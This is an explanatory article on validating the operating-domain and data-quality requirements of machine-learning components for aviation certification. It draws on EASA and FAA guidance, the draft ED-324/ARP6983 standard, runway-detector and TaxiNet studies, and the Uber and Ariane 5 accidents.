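# Validating the operational design domain and data quality requirements of a machine-learning component before aviation certification

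## What does it mean to validate the domain and data requirements of a learned component?

Machine learning (ML) is a way of making software in which an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters until the model reproduces a body of examples. Aircraft manufacturers and air traffic service providers want to use it for tasks that are hard to write down as rules, such as finding a runway in a camera image. Before such a component enters service, the applicant (the organisation seeking approval) has to convince an aviation authority that it is safe. For aircraft and their equipment, this process is called certification. Much of the safety argument for a learned component depends on two sets of requirements. One describes the conditions in which the component has to work, and the other describes the data that its developers use to train and test it. Validating these requirements means showing that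 they are correct and complete for the component's job.

Most aviation work on this subject concerns supervised, offline learning. "Supervised" means every training example includes the answer the model should give, and "offline" means the developers freeze the model before approval, so it no longer changes in flight.

### Conventional assurance

Tests cannot exercise every state of a flight computer, so aviation relies on disciplined development as well as on tests of the finished product. Engineers derive requirements for each system from the aircraft's functions, then use those to derive requirements for the software and hardware items inside the system. They trace each lower-level requirement to the higher-level one it serves, and each piece of source code to the requirement that justifies it. Testing then proceeds in the opposite direction, from item to system to aircraft, so the whole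 process is drawn as a V.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the main standards divide this work. ARP4754 governs system development, ARP4761 the safety assessment, DO-178 the software and DO-254 the hardware. The DEEL Certification Workgroup's *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists the validation of requirements as a separate step after their capture. The step is needed because a mistake in the requirements carries through to every later stage of the V-model.

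The safety assessment also determines how rigorous development must be. Developers assign each function a design assurance level based on what would happen if it failed: A if the effect could be catastrophic, B if hazardous, C if major, D if minor, and E if a failure would not affect safety. Air traffic systems have similar scales with numbered levels. Machine learning has so far stayed at the lower levels. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said it would at first accept no learned components containing items at level A or B. It also ruled out lowering an item's level merely because the item is part of a larger, more critical system. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft industry standard for aviation ML, gives the same maximum of level C for aircraft. The standard was still in development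 in June 2026, according to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a real case at level D, a pilot advisory function from Collins Aerospace. A compact neural network recommends a cruising altitude in place of a heavier conventional calculation, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins chose the function because so little depended on it, which let the company and the US Federal Aviation Administration concentrate on what new kinds of evidence a neural network needs.

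### Where a trained model breaks the chain

A programmer writing a runway detector by hand might write one routine to search for long converging edges, another to compare their angle with the expected perspective, and a third to look for painted markings. A reviewer could trace any line of this code to a requirement. A neural network trained for the same task consists of a general structure and a large number of numerical weights. No human chose the value of any weight, and a reviewer cannot tell from that value what the weight contributes to finding a runway.

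The usual measures of test coverage are also uninformative for neural networks. In conventional software, engineers record which parts of the code their tests have exercised, and an unexercised part indicates a missing test or code without a purpose. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can yield 100 per cent coverage.

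A learned component can still have an ordinary system requirement, such as "locate the runway with an angular error below a stated limit", which engineers can validate and test in the ordinary way. Conventional development would then add detailed software requirements, but in a learned component training examples take their place between the system requirement and the weights. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that tracing a learned parameter back to a requirement leads to the training data, so the data themselves need to be mapped to requirements. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) likewise holds that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process behind it.

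The data act as part of the specification. Several thousand labelled images of runways at dusk take the place of a written requirement about dusk, but they are less precise. A written requirement specifies the relevant feature, while the images also include whatever else was in view. If all the images come from one airport, nothing in them distinguishes runways in general from runways beside that airport's terminal. The model will also produce an output for conditions that no example covers, even though nobody has specified what that output should be.

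### The component, its domain and its data

The ML constituent is the part of a system that contains one or more trained models and the processing of their inputs and outputs. Developers treat it as a single unit for assurance, and it gives engineers the boundary they need between conventional development and learning. In the runway example, it would include the network, the code that crops and normalises each camera image, and the code that turns the network's raw output into a position, but not the camera or the cockpit display.

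The operational domain (OD) is the set of operating conditions under which the whole system is meant to work. Aviation has always recorded such conditions, but, as EASA observes, less formally than machine learning requires. The operational design domain (ODD) restates them in finer detail for the ML constituent, as parameters with ranges, distributions and dependencies. For example, "daylight, visibility above five kilometres" may be enough for a system engineer, but the ODD of a camera-based detector also needs limits on brightness, contrast and the blur that vibration causes. Dependencies matter because the permitted range of one parameter can depend on the value of another, so the true domain usually excludes some combinations of values that the separate ranges would allow. Werner and colleagues point out that the car industry uses "ODD" for the conditions of the whole system, which aviation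 calls the OD.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an ML constituent that supports take-off. The OD is the aircraft's flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and Mach number (speed relative to that of sound) at which it may fly. The constituent's ODD runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Heavier aircraft, such as freighters, often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the designers either meant to exclude freighters or missed a requirement. If they missed a requirement, an operator would discover the omission in service, and the domain as operated would extend to about Mach 0.5, beyond the specified limit.

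Data quality requirements (DQRs) are checkable requirements on the data used for training and testing. Those listed by EASA include accuracy and resolution, known origin, label quality, protection against corruption, independence between data sets, completeness and representativeness. A data set is complete if it covers every relevant region of the ODD, and representative if it follows the distribution of conditions that the component will meet in operation. A set with equal numbers of images for every kind of weather may be complete but not representative, because the proportion of images with fog may differ from how often fog occurs in operation. For the runway detector, one DQR might require two annotators to place the corners of the runway within a few pixels of each other, and another might require a minimum number of images for each combination of distance and sun angle.

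### Validation and verification

Verification means checking that a product meets its stated requirements, while validation means checking that those requirements are the right ones. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the draft aviation standard keeps this distinction for learned components. In the standard, "ML Validation" covers the requirements and logical architecture of the ML constituent, and "ML Verification" covers what the developers produce from them, including the data sets and the trained model.

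Suppose an applicant specifies the runway detector for daylight approaches to paved runways, with stated ranges for distance, sun angle and visibility. The data team collects images on flights during a dry summer. The images are all sharp and accurately labeled, and each combination of the three parameters has more images than the DQRs require. The data set passes verification. But no requirement covers the state of the runway surface, and the data set contains no wet runways. Standing water can reflect the sky and hide the painted markings, and the applicant has no evidence of how the detector behaves when this happens.

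Further verification would not have exposed the gap. The final test images come from the same campaign under the same requirements, so an excellent score on them is accurate but does not measure performance in rain. Ten times as many images from that summer would not change this. EASA calls this kind of unexpected input a "novelty", meaning data that fall inside the ODD as written but would fall outside it if the description had included a missing parameter. The wet-runway image has a permitted distance, sun angle and visibility, so a monitor that checked only those three values in flight would raise no alarm.

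An incorrect requirement is easier to find than a missing one. If the applicant had set a visibility limit of five kilometres for an aircraft that routinely lands in two, a reviewer could compare the two figures and object. The missing wet-runway condition has no figure to check, so a reviewer has to notice that it was left out. For this reason EASA wants specialists in the surrounding system, as well as specialists in the ML constituent, to review the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies. A data scientist might not know that pilots land on wet runways at the airports in question, and an operations engineer who does know this might not realise that a film of water affects the network.

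### The three data sets

The vocabulary of machine learning sets a trap at this point. Developers divide their data into three sets:

| Data set | What developers do with it |
|---|---|
| Training | Adjust the parameters of the model |
| Validation | Compare candidate models and tune settings such as the number of layers |
| Test | Measure the performance of the finished model |

Developers use the validation data set to choose between models, not to validate requirements. In the wet-runway case, it would contain only dry runways, like the other two data sets, and would help developers pick the best dry-runway detector. EASA itself uses "validation" for the review of requirements, for the evaluation of models during training, and in a heading on checks of data against the DQRs, although those checks would be verification under the definitions above.

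The value of the test data set depends on its separation from the training and validation data sets. EASA defines independence as having no data in common and a certain level of statistical independence. The second condition is harder to meet. Successive frames from one approach video are different images, but a model trained on one will perform well on the other, so a test set full of frames adjacent to training frames overstates the model's performance. Higher assurance levels require stricter separation, while some overlap may be acceptable for low-criticality uses. If the developers correct the training data and retrain the model after seeing a poor test result, the test data have influenced the model, and the applicant may need a new test set.

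### The W-shaped process

Learning assurance is EASA's term for the planned actions that give confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. EASA organizes these actions by extending the V-shaped development process into a W, which the draft industry standard also adopts. The first V covers learning, and the second covers implementing the trained model on the aircraft.

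The process starts from the requirements that system engineers allocate to the ML constituent. Developers refine the OD into an ODD, write the DQRs and validate both. They then collect, label and prepare data, check them against the DQRs, and divide them into the three sets. After choosing a type of model and a training method, they train candidates, compare them on the validation data set, and complete the first V by measuring the selected model on the test data set. In the second V, engineers convert the trained model into a form that runs on the aircraft's processor. Conversion can alter the outputs slightly, for instance through coarser arithmetic, so they test the converted model again before integrating it into the system. Engineers develop the conventional parts of the system in parallel, following an ordinary V.

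Requirements validation belongs mainly near the start, before anyone collects data. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) follows this order, starting with the intended function and its ODD and then designing a data set to comply with them. An ODD written to fit the available recordings will match them perfectly, so comparing the two can no longer show that anything is missing. This reverse order is tempting because recordings often exist already.

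Validation resumes during learning, because developers discover things about the domain that they could not have known at the outset. In the take-off example, Kaakai and colleagues suppose that there are too few recorded take-offs below sea level to train on, so the designers restrict the model to altitudes of zero feet and above. The ML constituent around it must still handle altitudes down to 1,300 feet below sea level. The restriction is a derived requirement, meaning that it arises during development and does not trace directly to a higher-level requirement. EASA expects the applicant to validate derived requirements like any others and to pass them to the system engineers and the safety assessment. This matters because Amsterdam's Schiphol airport lies a few metres below sea level, and some other part of the system must now handle a take-off there or prevent the use of the function.

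EASA allows the ODD to cover only the part of the OD in which the model performs as required, and suggests that developers could stop refining the ODD once the model reaches its performance targets. Limiting a component to what it can do is sound engineering, but this return loop also lets a developer improve a poor score by removing the conditions that caused it, until the ODD describes the model's strengths instead of the task. The main protection is the trace from each ODD parameter back to the OD, which makes every excluded region visible at system level, where someone must decide what happens when the aircraft flies into it. Even a complete trace cannot reveal conditions missing from the OD itself, such as wet runways if the OD also omits them.

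## What goes wrong when the domain or the data requirements are wrong?

A mistake in the ODD or the DQRs reaches the aircraft through the data. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a research report for EASA, treats the ODD as the basis for the data requirements, which guide what a team collects. A condition missing from the ODD is therefore likely to be missing from the collection plan too. One of the consortium's test cases, a speech recogniser for air traffic control, has to transcribe English with at most a tenth of the words wrong, regardless of accent. The project included French and Chinese accents. If the ODD specified only "English", a data team could follow it exactly and record only native speakers.

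### Errors in the requirements

Different errors in the requirements leave different holes in the data:

| Error | Example for a runway detector | Result in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Missing parameter | The ODD has no entry for water on the runway | No wet runways |
| Range too narrow | The ODD covers daylight only, but the aircraft also lands after dark | No night images |
| Missed dependency | The ODD treats time of day and cloud as unrelated | Every hour and every type of cloud, but no clear afternoons |
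| Missing DQR | No DQR specifies the camera | Sharper images than the aircraft's own camera produces |
| Wrong DQR | Annotators must mark the corners of the paving, but the landing calculation needs the corners of the marked runway | Consistent labels in the wrong place |

A missed dependency between parameters is hard to notice because each parameter can look fully covered by itself. Suppose the data team flies only on clear mornings and cloudy afternoons. Someone who checks time of day and cloud cover separately will find nothing missing, even though the data contains no images of the strong shadows on a clear afternoon.

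Comparing the labels of two annotators can expose careless mistakes, because careless annotators disagree with one another, but it won't expose a wrong label definition that both annotators followed.

All these errors differ from the case in which the requirement is correct but the data set fails to meet it. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, encountered that case when they trained a runway detector on images from LARD, a public runway data set. Their ODD gave ranges for the aircraft's distance, approach angles and attitude, but only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, about 64 per cent, lay inside those ranges. The team found this by comparing each image's recorded position and attitude with the limits, and it removed the other images before training. Ordinary verification is enough to catch such a failure,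 but it would not have shown whether the ranges themselves were right.

### Why the final test misses the error

As the wet-runway example showed, testing on images kept separate from the training images does not reveal a condition missing from both sets. The omission may first show up in operation.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean, states that a guarantee of performance on unseen data depends on the inputs fitting the distribution that developers identified from the requirements. "Unseen" data here means new examples of the specified conditions, so testing on such data does not establish how the component performs under other conditions.

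A test on unfamiliar airports can still miss failures if its images come from the same source as the training images. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) rendered landing approaches with two flight simulators and three virtual globes, which drape satellite pictures over a model of the Earth. They reserved about half of the airports for testing, so no model was trained on images of a test runway. A detector trained only on images from the X-Plane simulator did well on X-Plane images of the unfamiliar airports but poorly on images from all four other sources. A team with access only to X-Plane would have seen only the good result. Training on all five sources gave the best average performance. The experiment compares only synthetic sources, however, and the gap between a renderer and a real camera could be larger or smaller than the gaps between renderers.

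The same study contains a revealing comparison of label definitions. At an airport with several runways, an image may show one runway that the aircraft is correctly placed to land on and another for which it is slightly outside the permitted approach. Bougacha and colleagues trained two detectors with the same design and settings. For one, only runways inside the approach limits counted as targets. For the other, runways somewhat outside the limits counted too. The team then scored both detectors under both definitions, using mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises missed runways, false detections and badly placed boxes:

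| Detector | Test with strict labels | Test with broader labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with strict labels | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Trained with broader labels | 0.63 | 0.69 |

Each detector outscored the other under the definition used in its own training. Of the 8,178 runways just outside the limits, the strict detector found 4,632 and the broader one found 7,808. Which detector is better depends on whether the landing system needs to detect those runways. That can't be determined from the scores, so someone has to decide it when validating the data quality requirements.

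Errors in label position can go unnoticed in the same way. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) describe real images labelled automatically from the GPS positions of the aircraft and the runway, and warn that miscalibration can shift those labels. If the same shift affects the training and test images, a model that reproduces it will score better than one that locates the runway correctly. Bougacha and colleagues found that even an offset of a few metres at a runway corner made an annotation unusable. The same coordinates fell in slightly different places in different image sources, so they had to build a separate database of runway corners for each source.

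### TaxiNet

Boeing developed TaxiNet, an experimental system for steering an aircraft along a runway's centreline during taxiing. A neural network estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it from each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing. A conventional controller then used these estimates to steer the aircraft. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

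In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) looked for conditions in which the system failed. Boeing gave these outside researchers the network but at first did not tell them which images it had used for training, so they could not target known gaps in those images. In the X-Plane simulator, they varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, the time of day, the cloud type and the amount of rain. Some runs started up to eight metres from the centreline, so the researchers relaxed the requirement and gave the aircraft ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the line. It then had to stay within that distance until the 30-second run ended.

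In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met this relaxed requirement only 55.2 per cent of the time, and in 9.1 per cent of runs it left the runway. The researchers then reran the failing cases, giving the controller the aircraft's true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the fault was in the network.

The system did badly in dim early-morning light, and it veered off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where another runway crossed and obscured the markings. The effect of cloud depended on the time of day. At 8 am the system performed much worse under dark stratus cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it performed worse under a clear sky. The researchers compared images and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Cloud made the shadow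 much fainter. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. This is a missed dependency of the kind described above, because the system coped with clear skies earlier in the day and with cloud in the afternoon, but not with clear skies in the afternoon.

Human intuition about what would disturb the network was also unreliable. The researchers had included tyre marks on the runway as a parameter but dropped them after finding that they made almost no difference. An ODD that lists everything a pilot would find distracting may therefore include harmless conditions and still omit a harmful one.

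Fremont and colleagues retrained the network with the same training settings and number of images, but drew the images from the whole range of simulated conditions. The new network met the requirement in 82 per cent of runs, and its performance no longer depended on the time of day or the type of cloud. Since the amount of data had not changed, the gain most likely came from the conditions the new images covered. Spreading the samples more evenly over those conditions raised the success rate only to 83 per cent, but cut departures from the runway from 3.9 to 0.6 per cent.

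A training set with extra images of the intersection and the start of the runway brought the success rate to 86 per cent, but the aircraft still typically drifted several metres at the intersection, and it performed worse along the rest of the runway. When the researchers instead added intersection images to the existing training set and continued training, the success rate fell from 82 to 73 per cent. A developer who fills one gap in the data therefore has to test the whole domain again, because the added images can worsen performance elsewhere.

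The researchers described TaxiNet as a simple prototype and its remaining 14 per cent failure rate as clearly too high for a safety-critical system. The improved figures are also limited because the new training images and the test runs came from the same simulator and largely the same set of parameters, so both could omit other conditions in which the retrained networks would fail. The X-Plane result in *LARD 2.0* gives practical grounds for this concern.

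### Night, blur and sensor noise

Later tests on runway detectors produced similar failures, some of them on real photographs. Chigot and colleagues, from Airbus and French research institutions, trained a detector on 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports. They tested it on 200 daytime and 200 night images from eight other airports. Average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 58.60 by day and 15.21 at night. Both tests used the same eight airports, so unfamiliar places cannot explain the drop. An applicant whose ODD wrongly excluded night operations would have only the daytime figure.

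Adding synthetic images, half of them at night, raised the night score to about 43, even though the training set contained no real night images. The daytime score also rose, to between 65 and 68 with most ways of mixing the data. The synthetic images covered 199 airports, far more than the real images did, and Chigot and colleagues did not report a night score for a detector trained on synthetic daytime images alone, so part of the improvement at night may have come from the greater variety of airports. The night score still remained well below the daytime score.

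Dario and colleagues tested the effect of conditions that their six geometric parameters did not describe. Their detector failed on about 20 per cent of ordinary test images. This was a strict count, which included images where the detector had found the runway but placed its box inaccurately. They then altered the images digitally at three levels of severity. At the highest level, the failure rates were:

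| Change to the image | Images with a detection failure |
|---|---|
| Fog | 29% |
| Brightness | 61% |
| Defocus blur | 62% |
| Gaussian noise (random variation in the pixels) | 82% |

None of these changes affected the aircraft's recorded position and attitude, so someone who compared only those records with the ODD would have judged the damaged images the same as the originals. The written ODD excluded fog and other bad weather, but the image records contained no weather information, so the team could not check that condition.

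Fog caused the smallest increase in failures, although it might seem the obvious danger for a camera that has to find a runway. The ranking applies only to these settings, since the severity levels do not correspond to measured amounts of real fog or noise. The result is still a reason to test candidate parameters on the model before deciding which ones matter. Unlisted causes also vary widely, because blur and noise can come from a defective or badly calibrated camera as well as from the environment.

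### From a wrong output to a wrong decision

The consequences depend partly on how the component fails. In one night image that Chigot and colleagues examined, the detector trained on real daytime images drew no box. A landing system can recognise a missing output and hand the task back to the crew. A misplaced box is harder to deal with because it has the same form as a correct one. In the type of landing system that Bougacha and colleagues describe, the software crops the image around the box, locates the runway's corners inside the crop and calculates the aircraft's position from them. A misplaced box can therefore cause an error in the calculated position.

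Detectors attach a confidence score to each box, and developers set a threshold below which the system discards the box, but this offers only partial protection. In tests by Dario and colleagues on ordinary images, about 13 per cent of the boxes the detector reported were wrong by their strict standard, despite a threshold of roughly 0.7 out of 1. The confidence score comes from the same training as the box, so a gap in the training data can affect both. Separate monitors can reject some of the wrong boxes, but they also reject some correct ones.

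A data set can cover every condition and still leave a dangerous weakness in the component trained on it. ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, stores its advice in tables. For each combination of distance, angles, speeds and time, a table gives one of five pieces of horizontal advice: no manoeuvre, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The tables take up several gigabytes, so researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce them in less memory. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an exact compression method instead, compares five of the most widely used research networks with the original tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of cases where the tables required no manoeuvre, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of cases where they required a turn.

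Each table covers nearly 90 million situations, so missing data cannot explain the difference. Situations that require no manoeuvre are easier to learn because they take up a large and fairly uniform part of the table. They also dominate the average. If they made up nine in ten cases, a network with 98 per cent agreement on them and 60 per cent on the rest would still average 94 per cent. A team that required only complete data and high average accuracy could accept this network. The team also needs a requirement that treats situations that need a turn separately or gives them more weight.

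The figures do not show how often the networks would have caused a collision, because Boniol and colleagues counted any difference from the table as a disagreement. A weak left turn in place of a strong one counted the same as a turn in the opposite direction. But as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out, incorrect advice from a system of this family could direct a pilot towards the other aircraft. The crew would have little time to question the advice before acting on it.

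### Two failures outside machine-learning avionics

TaxiNet, the runway detectors and the ACAS Xu networks are research systems, so their failures are not accidents involving certified airborne ML. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) concludes that certification processes need significant advances before safety-critical airborne systems can safely use ML. Two accidents from other fields show what can happen in operation when a condition is omitted.

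In the first case, an automated Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the accident and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber allowed automated driving on that route at up to 45 miles per hour, in most weather and at any time of day. The road was dry and the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, so the conditions were within Uber's stated limits.

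The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not correctly predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because of concern about false alarms. The car was still travelling at 39 miles per hour just before it hit her.

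Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times without the company correcting the omission, so a large amount of testing does not prove that a domain is complete. The omission was only part of the cause of the accident. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment as a contributing factor. Its findings concern the design of the software rather than its training data, so the case is evidence only about incomplete operating conditions.

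The other accident, the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, involved no machine learning. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. Its engineers had reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4 with practically the same software. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the software converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold a number above 32,767. The value had stayed safely below that limit on Ariane 4, but it exceeded the limit on Ariane 5 because the new rocket built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

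The unit's specification required the processor to shut down after such an error. The backup unit ran identical software and had already failed for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to extreme positions to correct a deviation that did not exist, and the rocket disintegrated. The calculation that caused the error served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The engineers had kept it so that the software would remain the same as on Ariane 4.

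The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. Engineers tested the unit rigorously, in some respects under harsher environmental conditions than they expected on Ariane 5, but not on the new trajectory. In simulations of the complete flight, software models replaced the real navigation units. The trajectory was therefore missing from both the design and the tests, just as a condition left out of an ODD is missing from both the training and test data. The backup offered no protection because it shared the faulty assumption. Two neural networks trained on data collected to the same incomplete ODD could likewise fail together.

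After the Ariane 501 accident, simulations using the actual trajectory reproduced the failure. The Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals based on the predicted flight would have exposed it before launch.

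## What do regulators and standards bodies ask an applicant to show?

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States has finished an aviation rule specific to machine learning, so applicants must meet the existing general rules. In the United States, for example, the designer must show that a system performs its intended function and that the risk from its failures is acceptable. To work out what these rules require of an ODD or a set of DQRs, applicants use guidance, draft rules and project-specific agreements, which differ in legal weight.

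### EASA's concept paper

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, is the main European text. It covers systems that assist a person (EASA's Level 1) and systems that work with a person as a team (Level 2). EASA describes the contents as "a first set of usable objectives", not yet as definitive guidance, and warns that following them does not guarantee approval.

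EASA can apply the objectives to an individual project by referring to them in a Certification Review Item, which records how the applicant will deal with a particular certification issue. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has already done this with the first applications from several aircraft and equipment manufacturers.

The objectives that concern the domain and the data come in this order:

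| Step | Objective in Issue 02 | What the applicant does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DA-03 | Capture the ODD as a set of parameters |
| 2 | DA-04 | Capture the DQRs |
| 3 | DA-07 | Validate these requirements |
| 4 | DM-07 and DM-08 | Verify the collected data |

The applicant has no finished data set at step 3, so it has to base its first arguments for the ODD on knowledge of the aircraft and its operation.

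Issue 02 is more definite about what applicants should show than about how much evidence is enough. EASA suggests means of compliance for some objectives. It planned to complete them using research such as the MLEAP project, experience from certification projects, and industry standards. Applicants can also adapt the objectives to the risk of the application. In practice, much of the detail depends on what the applicant and EASA agree.

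Later objectives build on the validated requirements. To meet LM-04, for instance, an applicant must provide a quantified limit on how far the model's performance may fall between its development data and new data. This limit does not cover conditions that the ODD omits.

For the September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA also drew up questions that an authority could ask early in a project. They cover the boundaries of the operational domain, how the data were selected and labelled, and whether the validation evidence includes abnormal and edge-case conditions. Another question is what the system should not be used for. In the take-off example, an applicant who had to list the excluded uses would either have named freighters or noticed the mistake.

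### From guidance to European rules

EASA is now turning Issue 02 into formal rules, in stages set out in its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. It first proposes a general framework, then writes generic guidance and acceptable means of compliance (methods it recognises in advance as satisfying a rule). After that, it adapts the existing rules for each area of aviation, including aircraft design, flight operations, air traffic management and aerodromes.

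On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. The notice covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. It is a consultation draft, so it does not bind applicants. The comment period ended in early 2026.

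EASA planned a second notice for 2026 to apply the general framework to the rules for each area. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) still described the agency as moving towards such requirements. An applicant can therefore use NPA 2025-07 to anticipate the future rules, but cannot yet show compliance with them.

The notice responds to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. These requirements apply to aircraft indirectly, because the Act's *Article 108* says lawmakers must take them into account when writing aviation rules for AI systems used as safety components. In July 2026, an amending law extended this duty to rules made under seven more articles of the EU's civil aviation regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). It left aviation's existing authorities and approval procedures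 in place. Aircraft manufacturers will therefore meet the Act's data requirements as written into aviation rules.

Those data requirements are in Article 10 of the Act. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The data must also reflect the specific setting where people will use the system. Developers must manage the data's origin, labelling and cleaning, and identify any gaps that prevent compliance and how to fill them.

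Much of this overlaps with EASA's list of DQRs, but Article 10 measures completeness against the intended purpose, while DQRs usually measure it against the ODD. The difference matters when the ODD is wrong. For example, if the ODD omits water, a data set with no wet runways may be complete for that ODD, but it is incomplete for a detector meant to help aircraft land in ordinary weather.

Article 10 also covers developers' assumptions about what their data measure. Developers who label runway images from GPS positions, for example, assume that the camera and the positioning equipment are correctly aligned. If they write this assumption down, a reviewer can ask for evidence of the alignment. The article sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative", so aviation rules or the applicant will have to supply one.

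EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge (EASA, 2026). It also adds Level 3, or advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. A gap in the domain is more dangerous at this level because nobody may be present to notice that the aircraft has entered a condition the developers did not consider.

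On 5 December 2026, EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* still listed Issue 03 as "proposed". Issue 02 therefore remains the reference for a supervised component trained offline. The objective numbers in the table above come from Issue 02, and an applicant who cites them should name that issue in case the final Issue 03 changes them.

### The draft industry standard

Aviation authorities usually leave much of the detail to industry standards. A committee of engineers and regulators writes the standard, and each authority then recognises it as an acceptable way to comply with its own rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and EASA both recognised DO-178C, the software standard, in this way. ED-324/ARP6983 is meant to serve the same purpose for machine learning. It has two numbers because EUROCAE and SAE International are developing it together.

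The standard is late. SAE International and EUROCAE set up their joint committee in 2019, and the first SAE ballot on a draft closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The target for the companion reports, which contain use cases and supporting information, is the end of June 2027. Even if the committee meets both dates, applicants will have the standard for six months before they have these reports.

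The draft separates ML validation from ML verification, so an applicant needs evidence for each. For the runway detector, validation evidence might include the reason for each parameter in the ODD, the source of its limits, and comments from pilots who reviewed the list. Verification evidence might include the number of images at each sun angle, the results of label checks, and the detector's test scores.

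The committee also ties the amount of work to the consequences of failure. Before using the standard, system engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment, which identifies what could happen if each function failed. If the result is within the standard's limit of level C, the severity of the effect determines which objectives apply and what records the applicant must keep. The first issue does not cover information security or human factors.

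The standard will need more than publication to gain official standing. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA wants it to keep covering both aircraft and air traffic systems, address the whole development of an ML constituent, and reflect experience from a wide range of projects. EASA is also concerned that the standard may arrive too late to support the new European rules. The FAA has a more basic objection to the standard's approach, based on how the agency has handled its own first projects.

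### The FAA's case-by-case route

EASA started by writing general guidance, while the FAA prefers to start with particular products. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, creates no new requirements. In it, the FAA expects existing regulations to be adequate for "learned" AI, its term for a model that does not change in service. Where existing methods of showing compliance fall short, the FAA and the applicant work out a solution in a project-specific document called an issue paper.

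The FAA intends to generalise from these projects. It scheduled its first position papers on particular uses of AI for early 2026, and planned formal advisory circulars but set no date for them. It encourages applicants to begin with functions whose failure would do little harm, so that both sides gain experience before attempting more critical ones.

The FAA acknowledges in the roadmap that learning breaks the usual links between detailed and higher-level requirements. It lists whether a designer can adequately describe the system's operating environment as a topic for further research. An applicant who submits an ODD is in effect claiming that this can be done for that system.

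Under the FAA's roadmap, the developer must consider the conditions that the component will meet throughout the product's life, so an ODD based only on present-day operations may be too narrow. The FAA also gives the example of a system that monitors pilots' health but works better for some ethnic groups than for others. The designer would have to show that the system works for the whole community of pilots, so test data from only part of that community would not be enough.

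In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that it wants applicants to address. Bezzecchi and colleagues define them as follows:

| Characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
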